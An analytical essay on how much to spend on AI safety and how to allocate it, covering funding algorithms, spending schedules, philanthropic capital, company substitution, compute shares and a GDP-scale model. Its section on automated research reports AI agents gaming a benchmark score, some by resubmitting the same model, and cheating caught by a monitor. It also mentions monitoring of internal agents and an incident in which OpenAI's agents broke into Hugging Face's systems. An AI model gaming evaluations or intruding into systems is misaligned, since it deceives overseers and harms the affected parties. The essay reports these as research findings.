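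Ann values the first dollar equally in projects P and Q, but the value she places on an additional dollar falls to zero at $200,000 for P and at $400,000 for Q. On her own, she would give P $100,000 and Q $200,000. If Ben puts all his money into P, each of his grants lowers the value she places on her next dollar there, so she shifts some of her money to Q. She ends up giving P $67,000 and Q $233,000, although her opinion of both projects hasn't changed.

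One enthusiastic recommender can be enough to get an applicant funded. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve recommenders in three tracks and $34.33 million in total recommendations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, was due $1,607,000. Of this, $1,561,000 came from the three recommenders on the Freedom Track and only $46,000 from the six on the Main Track. The round also included a simulated recommender, which used the average of everybody's curves and directed $3.58 million.

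The S-process therefore equalises marginal value only as each recommender judges it. If two recommenders disagree about how dangerous AI is, one may think the other's last dollar was wasted. Averaging the recommenders' curves into a single set would remove that inconsistency, but it would also cut off funding for many projects that only a few informed people believe in. Because nobody can measure e(x), there is a good case for keeping some of the disagreement.

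The software also doesn't allow rising curves, so recommenders can't represent the S-shaped returns of a project that needs $500,000 before it can do anything. They can only approximate them with a flat line up to that amount.

In 2025 the fund began offering part of its money as matching pledges, which applicants receive only if other donors contribute. The algorithm scored applicants who accepted these pledges higher because it counted the outside money as part of the grant's effect. This is correct if the outside donors would otherwise have spent the money on something unrelated. If they would have given it to another AI safety group, the match mostly moves money within the field.

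*How the Donor Compass model works*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, uses a similar procedure to compare whole causes. Its example divides $100 million in steps of $10 million for a donor who cares about future generations and is neutral about risk. The first step goes to a biosecurity fund, the second to a nuclear fund, and so on, until biosecurity has $60 million and nuclear $40 million. The AI fund gets nothing because, in the model, its first dollar is worth a tenth as much as the first dollar given to either of the other two. If the donor gives less weight to the most optimistic outcomes, the estimated value of all three funds becomes negative, and a first $10 million goes entirely to GiveWell. The procedure is the same in both cases, so the result depends almost entirely on the curves that go into it.

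### Cook and Corlouer's spending schedule

The same rule applies across years. A dollar saved at interest rate r becomes 1 + r dollars next year, so a funder should spend until a dollar today removes as much risk as 1 + r dollars would remove next year. How much to spend now depends on the interest rate, how sharply returns fall within a year, and the chance that dangerous AI arrives before the funder can spend the savings.

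Cook and Corlouer's 2022 model works out the best schedule for a single funder who controls all the money committed to AGI safety, which they put at $4 billion. Their tool has around 40 settings. The most important are these:

- Money that the funder saves grows by 20 percent a year at first, slowing towards 8.5 percent.
- The crowding exponent is 0.3 for research, as before, and 0.2 for influence over AI developers, so doubling a year's spending on influence produces only 15 percent more of it.
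- Influence becomes more expensive as governments and companies start competing for it.
- The user enters a probability that AGI will arrive in each year, and a level of difficulty, which sets how much preparedness success requires.
- The 2 percent yearly discount on later success allows for other catastrophes and for events that would make the work useless.

The tool then searches numerically for the schedule with the highest chance of success when AGI arrives, though it doesn't always find the best one. The table gives the approximate share of its money that the funder should have spent each year up to 2030. It also shows how much better the schedule it finds is than spending a steady 4 percent a year, half on research and half on influence.

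| Median arrival of AGI | Easy: yearly rate / gain | Medium: yearly rate / gain | Hard: yearly rate / gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% / 38% | 30% / 39% | 35% / 12% |
| 2040 | 18% / 18% | 12% / 15% | 8% / 6% |
| 2050 | 15% / 12% | 10% / 12% | 5% / 2% |

All these rates are higher than the community's actual spending, which Cook and Corlouer estimated at no more than 3 percent a year. Someone who expected AGI around 2030 should have been spending about ten times as fast as the community was. If the problem is hard and AGI is decades away, saving is better in the model, partly because a funder needs a lot of preparedness before reaching the steep part of the S-shaped curve.

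Cook and Corlouer based their 20 percent growth rate on money in the effective altruism community, which by their figures grew from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022. Part of that growth came from new donors, who might have arrived regardless of how much earlier donors saved. An individual funder who saves a dollar earns an investment return of perhaps 5 or 8 percent, not the growth rate of the whole community.

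The assumed growth rate of savings can reverse the advice. Suppose a unit of research loses 10 percent of its value for each year it is delayed, because the dangerous system might arrive first. With an exponent of 0.3, the rule implies that spending should rise by about 12 percent a year if savings grow by 20 percent a year, but fall by about 3 percent a year if they grow by 8.5 percent. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that their model handles new donors poorly, but after some preliminary experiments they doubted that modeling them better would change the recommendations much.

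Other weaknesses are harder to quantify. The model has no separate term for research that other people fund, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest flaw, especially for anyone who expects AGI to be far off. It also treats the field as one actor. A reader who had built a rival model objected that a funder who controls only part of the money has to predict how other funders and AI developers will respond, which makes the problem a game. He also found errors that he thought made the numerical results unreliable. For example, the value of spending after a warning of imminent AGI depended on whether the user entered money in dollars or millions of dollars. Cook replied that this error didn't affect the main results, which assumed no spending after a warning.

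### When faster spending might do nothing

Another reader thought that a sharp rise in spending would "clearly" be a terrible idea, so he looked for the assumption behind the model's recommendation. In the discussion that followed, he offered two explanations: lavish spending might damage the field's reputation enough that the extra money did net harm, or funders might already be paying for every project that seemed worthwhile.

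Spending 35 percent of $4 billion means $1.4 billion a year, about twelve times what the main funders gave in 2022. With an exponent of 0.3, twelve times the money produces about 2.1 times the research, which is already a pessimistic assumption about how well the field could use the money. But the model's curve never becomes flat or turns down, so in the model another dollar always adds some value, and there is little reason to hold money back when AGI seems close.

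A large increase in funding can also do harm if it doesn't last. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund greatly increased the money available for AI safety, and people left jobs to start new organisations. The fund collapsed within months, leaving these organisations to compete for roughly the old amount of money. Some founders had made career changes that were hard to reverse.

As a possible extension to their model, Cook and Corlouer suggested letting returns depend on how quickly spending has grown. A field that expands by 30 percent a year might then use its money better than one that expands fivefold in a year. They left this out to keep the model usable, but by 2026 the effect of growth rate on returns had become the main practical question for AI safety funders.

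### The wave of new money

All seven co-founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. At the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, these pledges would be worth about $37.8 billion, and other employees have promised billions more. In the spring, people in the field expected that Anthropic might list its shares as early as October, which would make it much easier for the co-founders and employees to sell their shares. The listing wasn't certain, and the pledges aren't legally binding. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, holds an even larger fortune, though most of it may go to other causes.

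*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) estimates how much philanthropic money could reach AI safety and how much the field could use. Its spreadsheet starts with the assets of Anthropic's founders ($78.3 billion) and the OpenAI Foundation ($221.5 billion), then reduces them in stages to account for how much the owners can sell, how much they pay out each year, and what share goes to AI safety narrowly defined. Chuzeville calls the result a scenario and warns against treating it as a forecast.

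In his base case, money available for AI safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, 31 times his 2025 baseline of $0.22 billion, and then stays level. But he estimates that the field could responsibly use only $0.92 billion in 2028, or 4.2 times the baseline. The unused money adds up to about $20 billion by the end of 2032. The field catches up in 2033, and by 2035 it could absorb $14.86 billion a year, more than twice what is available.

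The multiples depend heavily on the baseline. Chuzeville's $0.22 billion is much less than the roughly $0.54 billion that the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025, on a broader definition of AI safety. His projected 2028 inflow is about 13 times that larger figure, and the amount he estimates the field can use is only 1.7 times it. If philanthropic giving triples in 2026, as it may, the field will spend about $1.6 billion that year, well above his estimate of what it can use in 2028. The different definitions explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

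His path for capacity after 2028 implies growth of about 49 percent a year, which is between the growth rate of the field's workforce from 2022 to 2025 (about 40 percent) and that of its grants (about 67 percent). Using the workforce rate moves the catch-up date to 2034, and using the grant rate moves it to 2032. The starting point matters more than the growth rate. If capacity were $1.6 billion in 2026 and grew by 49 percent a year, the field could absorb the whole inflow by 2030, and the backlog would be about $5 billion instead of $20 billion.

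The estimate of the inflow is even less certain. Both sources depend on the value of AI companies, and Chuzeville assumes that both become available in 2028, so a fall in AI share prices would reduce both at once. A change of one percentage point in the founders' stake in Anthropic changes the yearly figure by $326 million, more than his entire 2025 baseline.

The backlog also depends on assuming that money spent beyond a fixed capacity achieves nothing. On a smooth curve, that money would still produce some research. With Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3, spending 4.2 times as much produces 1.5 times as much research in a year, and spending 31 times as much produces 2.8 times as much. That would be an expensive way to buy research, but a funder who expected dangerous AI within a year or two might still choose it.

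Everyone else can save instead. Suppose savings earn 7 percent a year and dangerous AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any given year. A dollar saved from 2028 to 2033 grows to $1.40 and has a 59 percent chance of still being useful, so its expected value is 83 cents of useful spending in 2033. Saving is better if the next dollar spent in 2028 would remove less than 83 percent as much risk as the next dollar spent in 2033. If the yearly chance of arrival is 25 percent, that threshold drops to 33 percent, which makes the case for spending immediately much stronger.

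If the large sums expected from 2028 will arrive anyway, a dollar in 2027 is probably worth more than a dollar in 2029, because less other money is available for the same projects in 2027. Today's funders should then spend their savings sooner, especially on training and new organisations that would help the field use more money later.

### Spending billions on media and politics

Some writers argue that absorptive capacity isn't a problem if the money goes to the right things. A 2026 post in the newsletter The Counterfactual concedes that AI safety research can't absorb billions, since only a few thousand people work on AI risk. But it argues that mass media, movement building and politics could, because those industries already exist and have experience spending money. A blockbuster film costs $200 million to $300 million to make and promote, and Barack Obama's 2012 campaign spent $1.1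 billion.

The case for sustained publicity is that it could turn the public's weak support for AI safety rules into political pressure. Large majorities of Americans support such rules but vote on other issues. In the Yale Youth Poll of spring 2026, AI came near the bottom of a list of 30 issues, at 24 percent, compared with 84 percent for the cost of living.

Advertisers and film studios could certainly take the money, but this doesn't establish how much risk the last billion would remove. The post's main example, the documentary *The AI Doc*, took only $713,480 at American cinemas, or about 64,000 tickets, despite good reviews and an Oscar-winning director. The post attributes this to the lack of a streaming platform behind the film, such as Netflix, where *The Social Dilemma* reached 100 million households. That may be right, but it would mean that distribution matters more than the size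 of the budget.

The comparison with industry lobbying also suggests a smaller sum. According to the post, AI companies spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, a political committee linked to OpenAI has $125 million, and Meta is spending $65 million on state elections, about $295 million in total. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, spent $310,000 in 2025. This imbalance is a good reason to think the next few million dollars for safety advocacy would be unusually valuable. But matching the industry would take hundreds of millions, and the post gives little evidence about what the billions beyond that would achieve.

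By law, American private foundations can't fund political campaigns and can do little to support lobbying, so some of the new money couldn't go to politics. Individual donors have more freedom, so those who plan to give their shares to a foundation have a reason to consider political giving first.

### The shortage of grantmakers

A different view is that good projects exist but too few people have time to find and check them. By one estimate, only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team gave out $140 million in 2025 with three grant investigators, or about $47 million each.

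The team's recent growth gives some direct evidence on returns. It gave about $40 million in 2024, so its yearly spending rose 3.5-fold. The post in The Counterfactual quotes Julian Hazell, a grantmaker on the team, as saying that it tripled its staff and roughly tripled its grants while the impact per dollar stayed about the same. If returns were logarithmic in yearly spending, the value of the marginal dollar would have fallen by about 70 percent. If Hazell is right, the team had been turning away projects nearly as good as the ones it funded. But he is judging his own team's grants, and most of the results aren't in yet.

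If each investigator could keep granting $47 million a year, Chuzeville's $6.84 billion would need about 150 investigators. Training that many would take some years, but it's a small number for most industries. A larger and more varied group would also reduce the damage from any one funder's mistakes, since more than half of philanthropic AI safety money has come through Coefficient Giving. The supply of good projects would then become the limit, because a grantmaker can't give out $47 million well if only $10 million worth of good applications arrive.

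Others want to rely less on grantmakers by paying for results. The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million for a private crewed spacecraft, and 26 teams together spent more than $100 million trying to win it. Five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines that met a set standard, and three had qualified by 2020. Funders can spend large sums this way with few staff because they only have to define success and check whether it has been achieved.

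Prizes are harder to use in AI safety. A funder could offer one for secure hardware or for reproducing an important result, and judges could tell whether someone had won. It's much less clear how they would recognise a method for aligning systems that don't exist yet, and a prize for passing today's tests might mainly reward skill at passing tests. Prizes can also go unclaimed, as the Google Lunar XPRIZE did.

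### When outside money replaces company money

So far we have assumed that each dollar adds to the field's total spending. But AI companies have commercial reasons to fund safety work, since it protects their brands and helps them avoid lawsuits and regulation. A profit-seeking company would fund this work until another dollar spent on safety earned it as much as another dollar spent on making its models more capable. If a philanthropist then pays for some of the same work, the company can cut its own spending by the same amount.

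Suppose a company would spend $50 million on training its models to refuse harmful requests. If a donor gives $20 million to an outside group that develops and publishes equally useful methods, the company needs to spend only $30 million. Total spending is still $50 million, and the donor has in effect given the company $20 million, which it may well spend on capability research. The donation raises total spending only if it exceeds the $50 million the company would have spent.

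Outside work can fully replace a company's own only if it is a perfect substitute, and often it isn't. Independent tests of a company's models are valuable partly because the company didn't run them. Published methods can also help developers that would never have paid for the research. Inside a company, a researcher who cares about preventing catastrophe may do the same job differently from one trying to satisfy a checklist.

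The size of company budgets also limits how much company spending donors can replace. The three largest companies spent an estimated $45 million in 2025, less than a tenth of what philanthropists gave that year. Even if donors had replaced all of it, most of their money would still have added to the total. But the estimate leaves out most of the cost of chips, and company spending may be rising. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which gave companies a much stronger commercial reason to invest in safety and security. As companies spend more on their own, outside donors risk replacing more of that spending.

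A more radical version of the argument applies to governments and the public too. Visible accidents make people worry, which leads to more safety effort and fewer accidents, and then people relax again. Safety work that prevents small accidents would then reduce the pressure for stronger measures, and might even do harm if a frightening but contained failure would otherwise have led to a treaty. The accidents would also hurt people, and the argument is speculative because it assumes that politicians would respond to a disaster with good laws and that a failure large enough to frighten them would stay contained.

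The equal-marginal rule can account for outside money replacing company money. If an outside dollar causes companies to withdraw d dollars from the same work, its value is the slope of the returns curve times (1 − d). Suppose another million dollars spent on refusal training would remove 0.03 percent of the baseline risk but replace 80 cents of company money per dollar, while another million spent on ways to verify an AI treaty would remove 0.01 percent and replace nothing. After adjusting for replacement, the reductions are 0.006 and 0.01 percent, so the treaty work should get the money. Nobody appears to have estimated d for any kind of safety research, but it's probably highest for work that makes today's products more reliable, and close to zero for work that no company would pay for.

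If donors put large sums into campaigns for AI regulation, the industry will probably increase its own lobbying and cancel part of the gain. The donors would still make a net gain if the public trusted them more than the companies, or if the industry's extra lobbying also had diminishing returns.

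## Compute and AI agents as inputs to safety research

A funder can buy computing time much faster than it can train researchers. Until recently this made little difference, because computing time was useful only if people ran experiments with it. AI companies now give part of that work to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, including writing and running code. If agents could do everything a researcher does, funders could buy almost unlimited research, and absorptive capacity would matter far less.

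### What cheaper research does to returns

Cheaper research raises the value of the next dollar, but on a logarithmic curve this advantage shrinks as the field spends more. Suppose a field has spent $1 billion on research before AI agents cut the price to a tenth. Each new dollar then buys ten times as much research, but it also moves the field along the curve ten times as fast. The table gives the value of the next dollar as a multiple of the value of the last dollar spent before the price fell.

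| New spending | Next dollar without agents | Next dollar with agents |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| $100 million | 0.91 | 5.0 |
| $1 billion | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| $9 billion | 0.10 | 0.11 |

After $9 billion, the field has done about nine times as much work as it would have done without agents, or a little over three extra doublings. But the next dollar is worth only a tenth more than it would have been without them. If marginal efficacy instead falls with the square root of total work, the next dollar is still worth more than three times as much.

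A one-off fall in the price of research therefore brings a large early gain, then a steeper decline. Agents would have to keep getting cheaper or better to delay the decline for long. The calculation also assumes agents can do all of the work, but the evidence so far is that they can do some kinds much better than others.

### Agents with a score to improve

The strongest results come from an Anthropic study. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten known faults in language models:

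- sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief)
- jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request because of a trick in its wording)
- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success)
- concealing uncertainty

All ten already had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure their own progress.

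Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and disqualified it if its general abilities had clearly dropped. The agents posted their results to a shared forum and tried again. On all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

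Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on seven of the faults and contributed 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while the researchers supplied about four ideas per fault.

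An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while Anthropic pays its human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $128, not counting the chips, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours. The agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

The main experiments used five agents per fault, so they don't measure what a sixth would add. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from the sycophancy experiment, the agents closed 17.1 percent of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23.3 percent. Each condition was run only once, but the result suggests that agents duplicate one another's work, as people do, and that sharing results partly prevents this. Of the methods the agents tried for sycophancy, 98 percent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic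 answers, so a tenth agent built on the same model would probably try another variation of that method.

Trying more methods also has diminishing returns. If the quality of each method were an independent draw from a bell curve, the best of 10 would be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, so returns diminish faster than logarithmically. Agents that build on earlier results can do better than this. But part of the gain from extra attempts is luck in the scoring, and some agents tried to exploit it. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted the same model for another chance at a higher score.

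The methods lowered scores for following instructions on all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The capability check was too coarse to catch this, because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

In a smaller experiment closer to what companies would need, the agent (Claude Sonnet 5) worked on an early version of a slightly stronger model, Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it raised that version's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent was optimising its score on this audit, which covered only the ten faults.

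### Open-ended questions

Much alignment research has no benchmark score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One asked how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect that a model's data has drifted from what it was trained for. The agents had six days, $3,000 in model fees for each question and a separate budget for chips. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

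The agents did all the engineering without help, which surprised most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They made poor decisions about what to try and when to give up. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents tested promising ideas on tiny datasets and dropped them when the first results were poor. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, often for the same faults the human experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research.

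Both agents spent less than half of their model budgets, although the instructions encouraged them to use the money. A larger budget probably wouldn't have helped, because money wasn't limiting the work.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. But a rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. Both this study and Anthropic's main experiments used Opus 4.8, so the gap between their results probably comes more from the tasks than from the model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

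How much agents change the returns to safety spending therefore depends on where the risk comes from. Agents can make the next dollar much more valuable if catastrophe would come from faults that researchers can already measure. But nobody has a benchmark yet for faults that appear only in stronger systems, which Chen and colleagues list among the main limits of their method. They also expect harder faults to show up only in tasks that last for days, so each attempt would need far more compute than half an hour on one chip.

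### Human review as the limit

Even well-behaved agents could produce misleading research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that many alignment research tasks lack clear criteria for success and are hard for people to supervise. Agents could therefore make a convincing case that the next system is safe, with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe system, which they could have held back if they had known the research had failed.

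Adding AI agents that share the same blind spots would increase the field's output without reducing risk any further. If a hundred copies of one model make the same mistake, their results will agree and still be wrong.

When agents do most of the research, the time people need to check it can limit how many projects a team finishes. Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours, ten of which go into choosing the question and checking the answer. If agents do the other 90 hours, a team with 1,000 hours a month can finish 100 projects instead of ten. Beyond that, extra chips add nothing unless checking gets faster. If agents' work is unfamiliar and checking it raises those ten hours to 30, the team can finish only 33 projects.

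Kirgis and colleagues ran into this limit because experts needed days to grade each paper. Chen and colleagues largely avoided it. People had to check each benchmark only once, by reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses, and could then use it to score as many methods as the agents proposed. Building good benchmarks may therefore be one of the better uses of researchers' scarce time, where a good benchmark is possible.

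People can see little of the work that Anthropic's AI agents do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated system flags about 100,000 records of their activity each week for further automated review, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person. The system checks for dangerous behaviour, not research quality, which would take a reviewer longer to judge.

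### Gan's curve for safety compute

Agents need chips, and safety research competes for them with capability research and paying customers. Gan models how much safety knowledge a larger share buys during a takeoff period of 18 months, which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. Safety research normally gets 5 percent of the lab's compute. If its share is s, the amount that researchers learn each month, relative to the usual amount, is

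½ + ½ × √(s / 5%).

Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since staff can, for example, study models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, an isoelastic curve with η = 0.5. The last column below shows how much of the later hazard remains after a year of research, using Gan's estimate that each month at the usual share adds 0.086 units of knowledge.

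| Safety's share of compute | Learning relative to usual | Extra learning from one more percentage point, as a share of usual | Later hazard remaining after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 5.0% | 36% |
| 10% | 1.21 | 3.5% | 29% |
| 14.77% | 1.36 | 2.9% | 25% |
| 20% | 1.50 | 2.5% | 21% |
| 45% | 2.00 | 1.7% | 13% |

Doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent adds about 21 percent to learning, and almost tripling it adds about 36 percent. At the usual 5 percent share, each percentage point accounts for an average of 20 percent of the learning, but the next point adds only 5 percent. A lab that estimated the value of more chips by dividing its safety progress by its safety compute would therefore overestimate it fourfold.

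The gain from extra compute depends heavily on the assumed curve. If three quarters of learning needed no dedicated compute, doubling the share would add only 10 percent. If the compute-dependent half grew with the fifth root of the share instead of the square root, doubling would add 7 percent. Gan uses both values in his sensitivity tests.

In the main scenario, customers give up services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the takeoff period, which frees up the extra compute for safety. This supports a constant safety share of 14.77 percent and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. Using the same budget mostly at the start lowers it to 51 percent. If the initial probability is 25 percent, using the budget mostly at the start lowers it to about 14 percent.

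The table shows how fast returns fall as the budget grows, given the early schedule and a starting risk of 75 percent. In the last two columns, the lab may also take compute from capability research.

| Services customers give up | Risk, customers pay | Points removed per 1% of services, latest step | Risk, research may pay too | Points removed per 1% of services, latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
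| 11.5% | 51.0% | 2.1 | 51.0% | 2.1 |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 0.65 | 33.9% | 0.74 |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 0.17 | 21.1% | 0.37 |

Returns to safety compute fall more slowly if some of it comes from capability research as well as from customers, because slower capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives. In the 14.77 percent case, taking a little more compute from capability research cuts hazard 25 percent more than taking the same amount from customers, but it also makes everybody wait longer for better models. Gan finds that at small budgets it is better to take the compute from customers if they can use all the chips that capability research frees at the end of the takeoff. If they can't, some of the compute should come from capability research even at small budgets.

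### Why early compute is worth more

The best early schedule Gan found gives safety more than a third of all compute at the start, then cuts the share in steps back to 5 percent by the time the lab is halfway to the final capability level. A much simpler rule does nearly as well, lowering the risk to 52.1 percent. It gives safety 25.8 percent of compute until the lab is three tenths of the way to that level, and 5 percent after that.

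Early research is worth more in this model because knowledge lowers all later hazard, and three quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of capability development. Customers also lose less when the lab uses compute for research early. The lab's stock of chips doubles every six months, so one percentage point of it at the start is an eighth as many chips as at month 18, and the models that customers lose access to are weaker.

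The second reason depends on the assumption that learning follows safety's *share* of compute. Under this assumption, researchers learn as much from a 5 percent share at the start as they do 18 months later, when that share contains eight times as many chips. Gan notes that if learning also grew with the square root of the lab's total compute, the growth in chips would no longer be a reason to spend early, although the other reasons would remain.

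The baseline also leaves out most of what automated safety researchers might contribute. Gan assumes that stronger models make capability research ten times as fast by the end of the takeoff, but that a month of safety research at a given share always adds the same knowledge. If stronger models also speed up safety research, a lab has a reason to wait for them. He calculates that waiting could be better only if safety research became more than 3.16 times as productive over the takeoff, and even then it might not be. Anthropic's results make such an increase plausible for measurable faults, but the rejected papers give little reason to expect it for open questions.

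A lab may not need to settle this before choosing an allocation. Gan compares 13 versions of safety research, which differ in how productive the research is and whether its results carry over to stronger models, among other things. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't also advance capability, with an 11.5 percent budget, a single constant allocation chosen in advance comes within 0.15 percentage points of the best constant allocation chosen with full knowledge. When safety work does advance capability, an allocation chosen in advance can fall short by up to 5.9 points if customers can use all the freed chips.

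### Where Gan's numbers come from

In Gan's model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a month of safety research at the usual share reduces later hazard by 8.3 percent. Gan fitted this figure to risk judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In a worked example, the group puts the chance of losing control of AI at 75 percent if development proceeds at full speed and 40 percent if developers must first show that their systems are safe. Gan treats the 40 percent figure as the result of pausing capability research for 12 months at the start, which he acknowledges is a modelling choice.

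That choice largely determines how productive safety research is. Lowering the risk from 75 to 40 percent means cutting cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.51, which is 37 percent of its starting level. This is largely why the companion paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates that a year of research at the usual share leaves about 36 percent of later hazard. If the forecasters had thought a year's pause would lower the risk only to 65 percent, a year of research would remove about 24 percent of later hazard instead of 64 percent, ignoring the small hazard during the pause.

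Gan assumed the square root, the half that needs no compute and the starting shares. The fall from 25 to 14 percent isn't independent support either, because for that case he assumed that a pause cuts hazard by the same proportion. The results are useful for comparing ways to use compute, but they are weak evidence that more safety compute would halve actual risk.

### How much compute safety gets

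In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measures that the company wants to make public, including how it divides its compute. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. The share was about 12 percent for research that AI carried out. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company also cautions that compute is an imperfect measure of safety effort, since some safety research depends more on people.

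Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of research compute, while Gan's 5 percent is a share of all compute. Gan's scenario starts with 55 percent of compute going to research, so safety's 5 percent is about 9 percent of research compute. With the same split, Anthropic's 6 percent would be 3.3 percent of all compute, so Gan's scenario may start with a larger share of compute going to safety research than Anthropic devotes to it.

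Safety's share of research compute is still large in dollars. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company's bill for computing and infrastructure came to just under $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of almost $40 billion. If research takes between half and three quarters of that, safety's 6 percent share is worth $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year. That is two to three times what the main philanthropic funders gave to AI safety in 2025, and far more than the $45 million a year implied by a count of safety staff at the three largest companies. The estimate depends on one week's figures and on Anthropic's own definition of safety work, which no outsider has checked. If it is roughly right, estimates of the field's total resources that leave out company compute are much too low. Compute spending is also growing fourfold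 each year, so safety compute would grow as fast even if its share stayed the same.

Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues that companies spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. On his curve, raising Anthropic's share from 6 percent to a third would increase safety learning by about 68 percent. At the spending rate above, the first 21 percentage points of that increase would cost another $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year, and the remaining 47 would cost a further $4.3 billion to $6.4 billion a year.

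## How much society should spend in total

The budgets discussed so far were fixed, and the question was how to divide them. A government could also ask how large the total should be, given what its citizens would give up to pay for it. Jones estimates this for the United States by combining the saturating curve with a dollar value for human life. He concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP every year on reducing extinction risk from AI is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if people place no value on future generations.

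### One period, one risk

In Jones's model, a typical person lives through one dangerous period of T years. They have income y, spend x of it on reducing the risk, and consume the rest, c. At the end of the period humanity goes extinct with probability δ(x). Otherwise the person enjoys a future worth V. They choose x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V,

where u converts consumption into wellbeing and β discounts the future for delay.

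Spending one more dollar costs u′(c), the wellbeing that the dollar would have bought. It also lowers the risk of extinction by −δ′(x), which is worth −δ′(x) × β × V. At the best level of spending, these are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

Dividing by u′(c) gives the value of the future in money, L = β × V / u′(c). Since δ(x) = p × (1 − e(x)), the condition becomes the threshold rule applied to the last dollar, p × e′(x) × L = 1, where e′(x) is marginal efficacy.

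Jones rearranges the same condition into three factors. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, then

s / (1 − s) = elasticity × δ(x) × L / c.

Jones estimates the optimal share of GDP to spend by multiplying three factors. The first is the elasticity, which is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1 percent. The second is the remaining risk, and the third is the value of a life as a multiple of yearly consumption. For a rough answer, he uses an elasticity of 0.01 (a guess he finds plausible), a risk of 1 percent, and a life worth 180 times yearly consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). The result is 1.8 percent of GDP. Jones called spending at least this much "likely optimal" in a January 2025 draft, then softened this to "could be optimal" in March.

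### What ξ stands for

For a fuller answer he uses his saturating curve, written here as the risk that remains:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × exp(−αNx).

Here δ₀ is the baseline risk p, φ is the removable share as before, and N is the number of people who each spend x. Few people have intuitions about α, so Jones calculates it from ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, using αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ). With his baseline values of 0.5 for both φ and ξ, spending a year's GDP lowers a 1 percent risk to 0.75 percent.

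No data determine ξ. Jones sets it to the middle of its range and then varies it from 0 to 0.99. With American GDP at about $31 trillion, the baseline implies that the first $1 billion removes about 0.0011 percent of the risk. Under the most optimistic assumptions, where ξ is 0.99 and all the risk is removable, $100 billion removes 1.5 percent of the risk and $400 billion removes about 6 percent.

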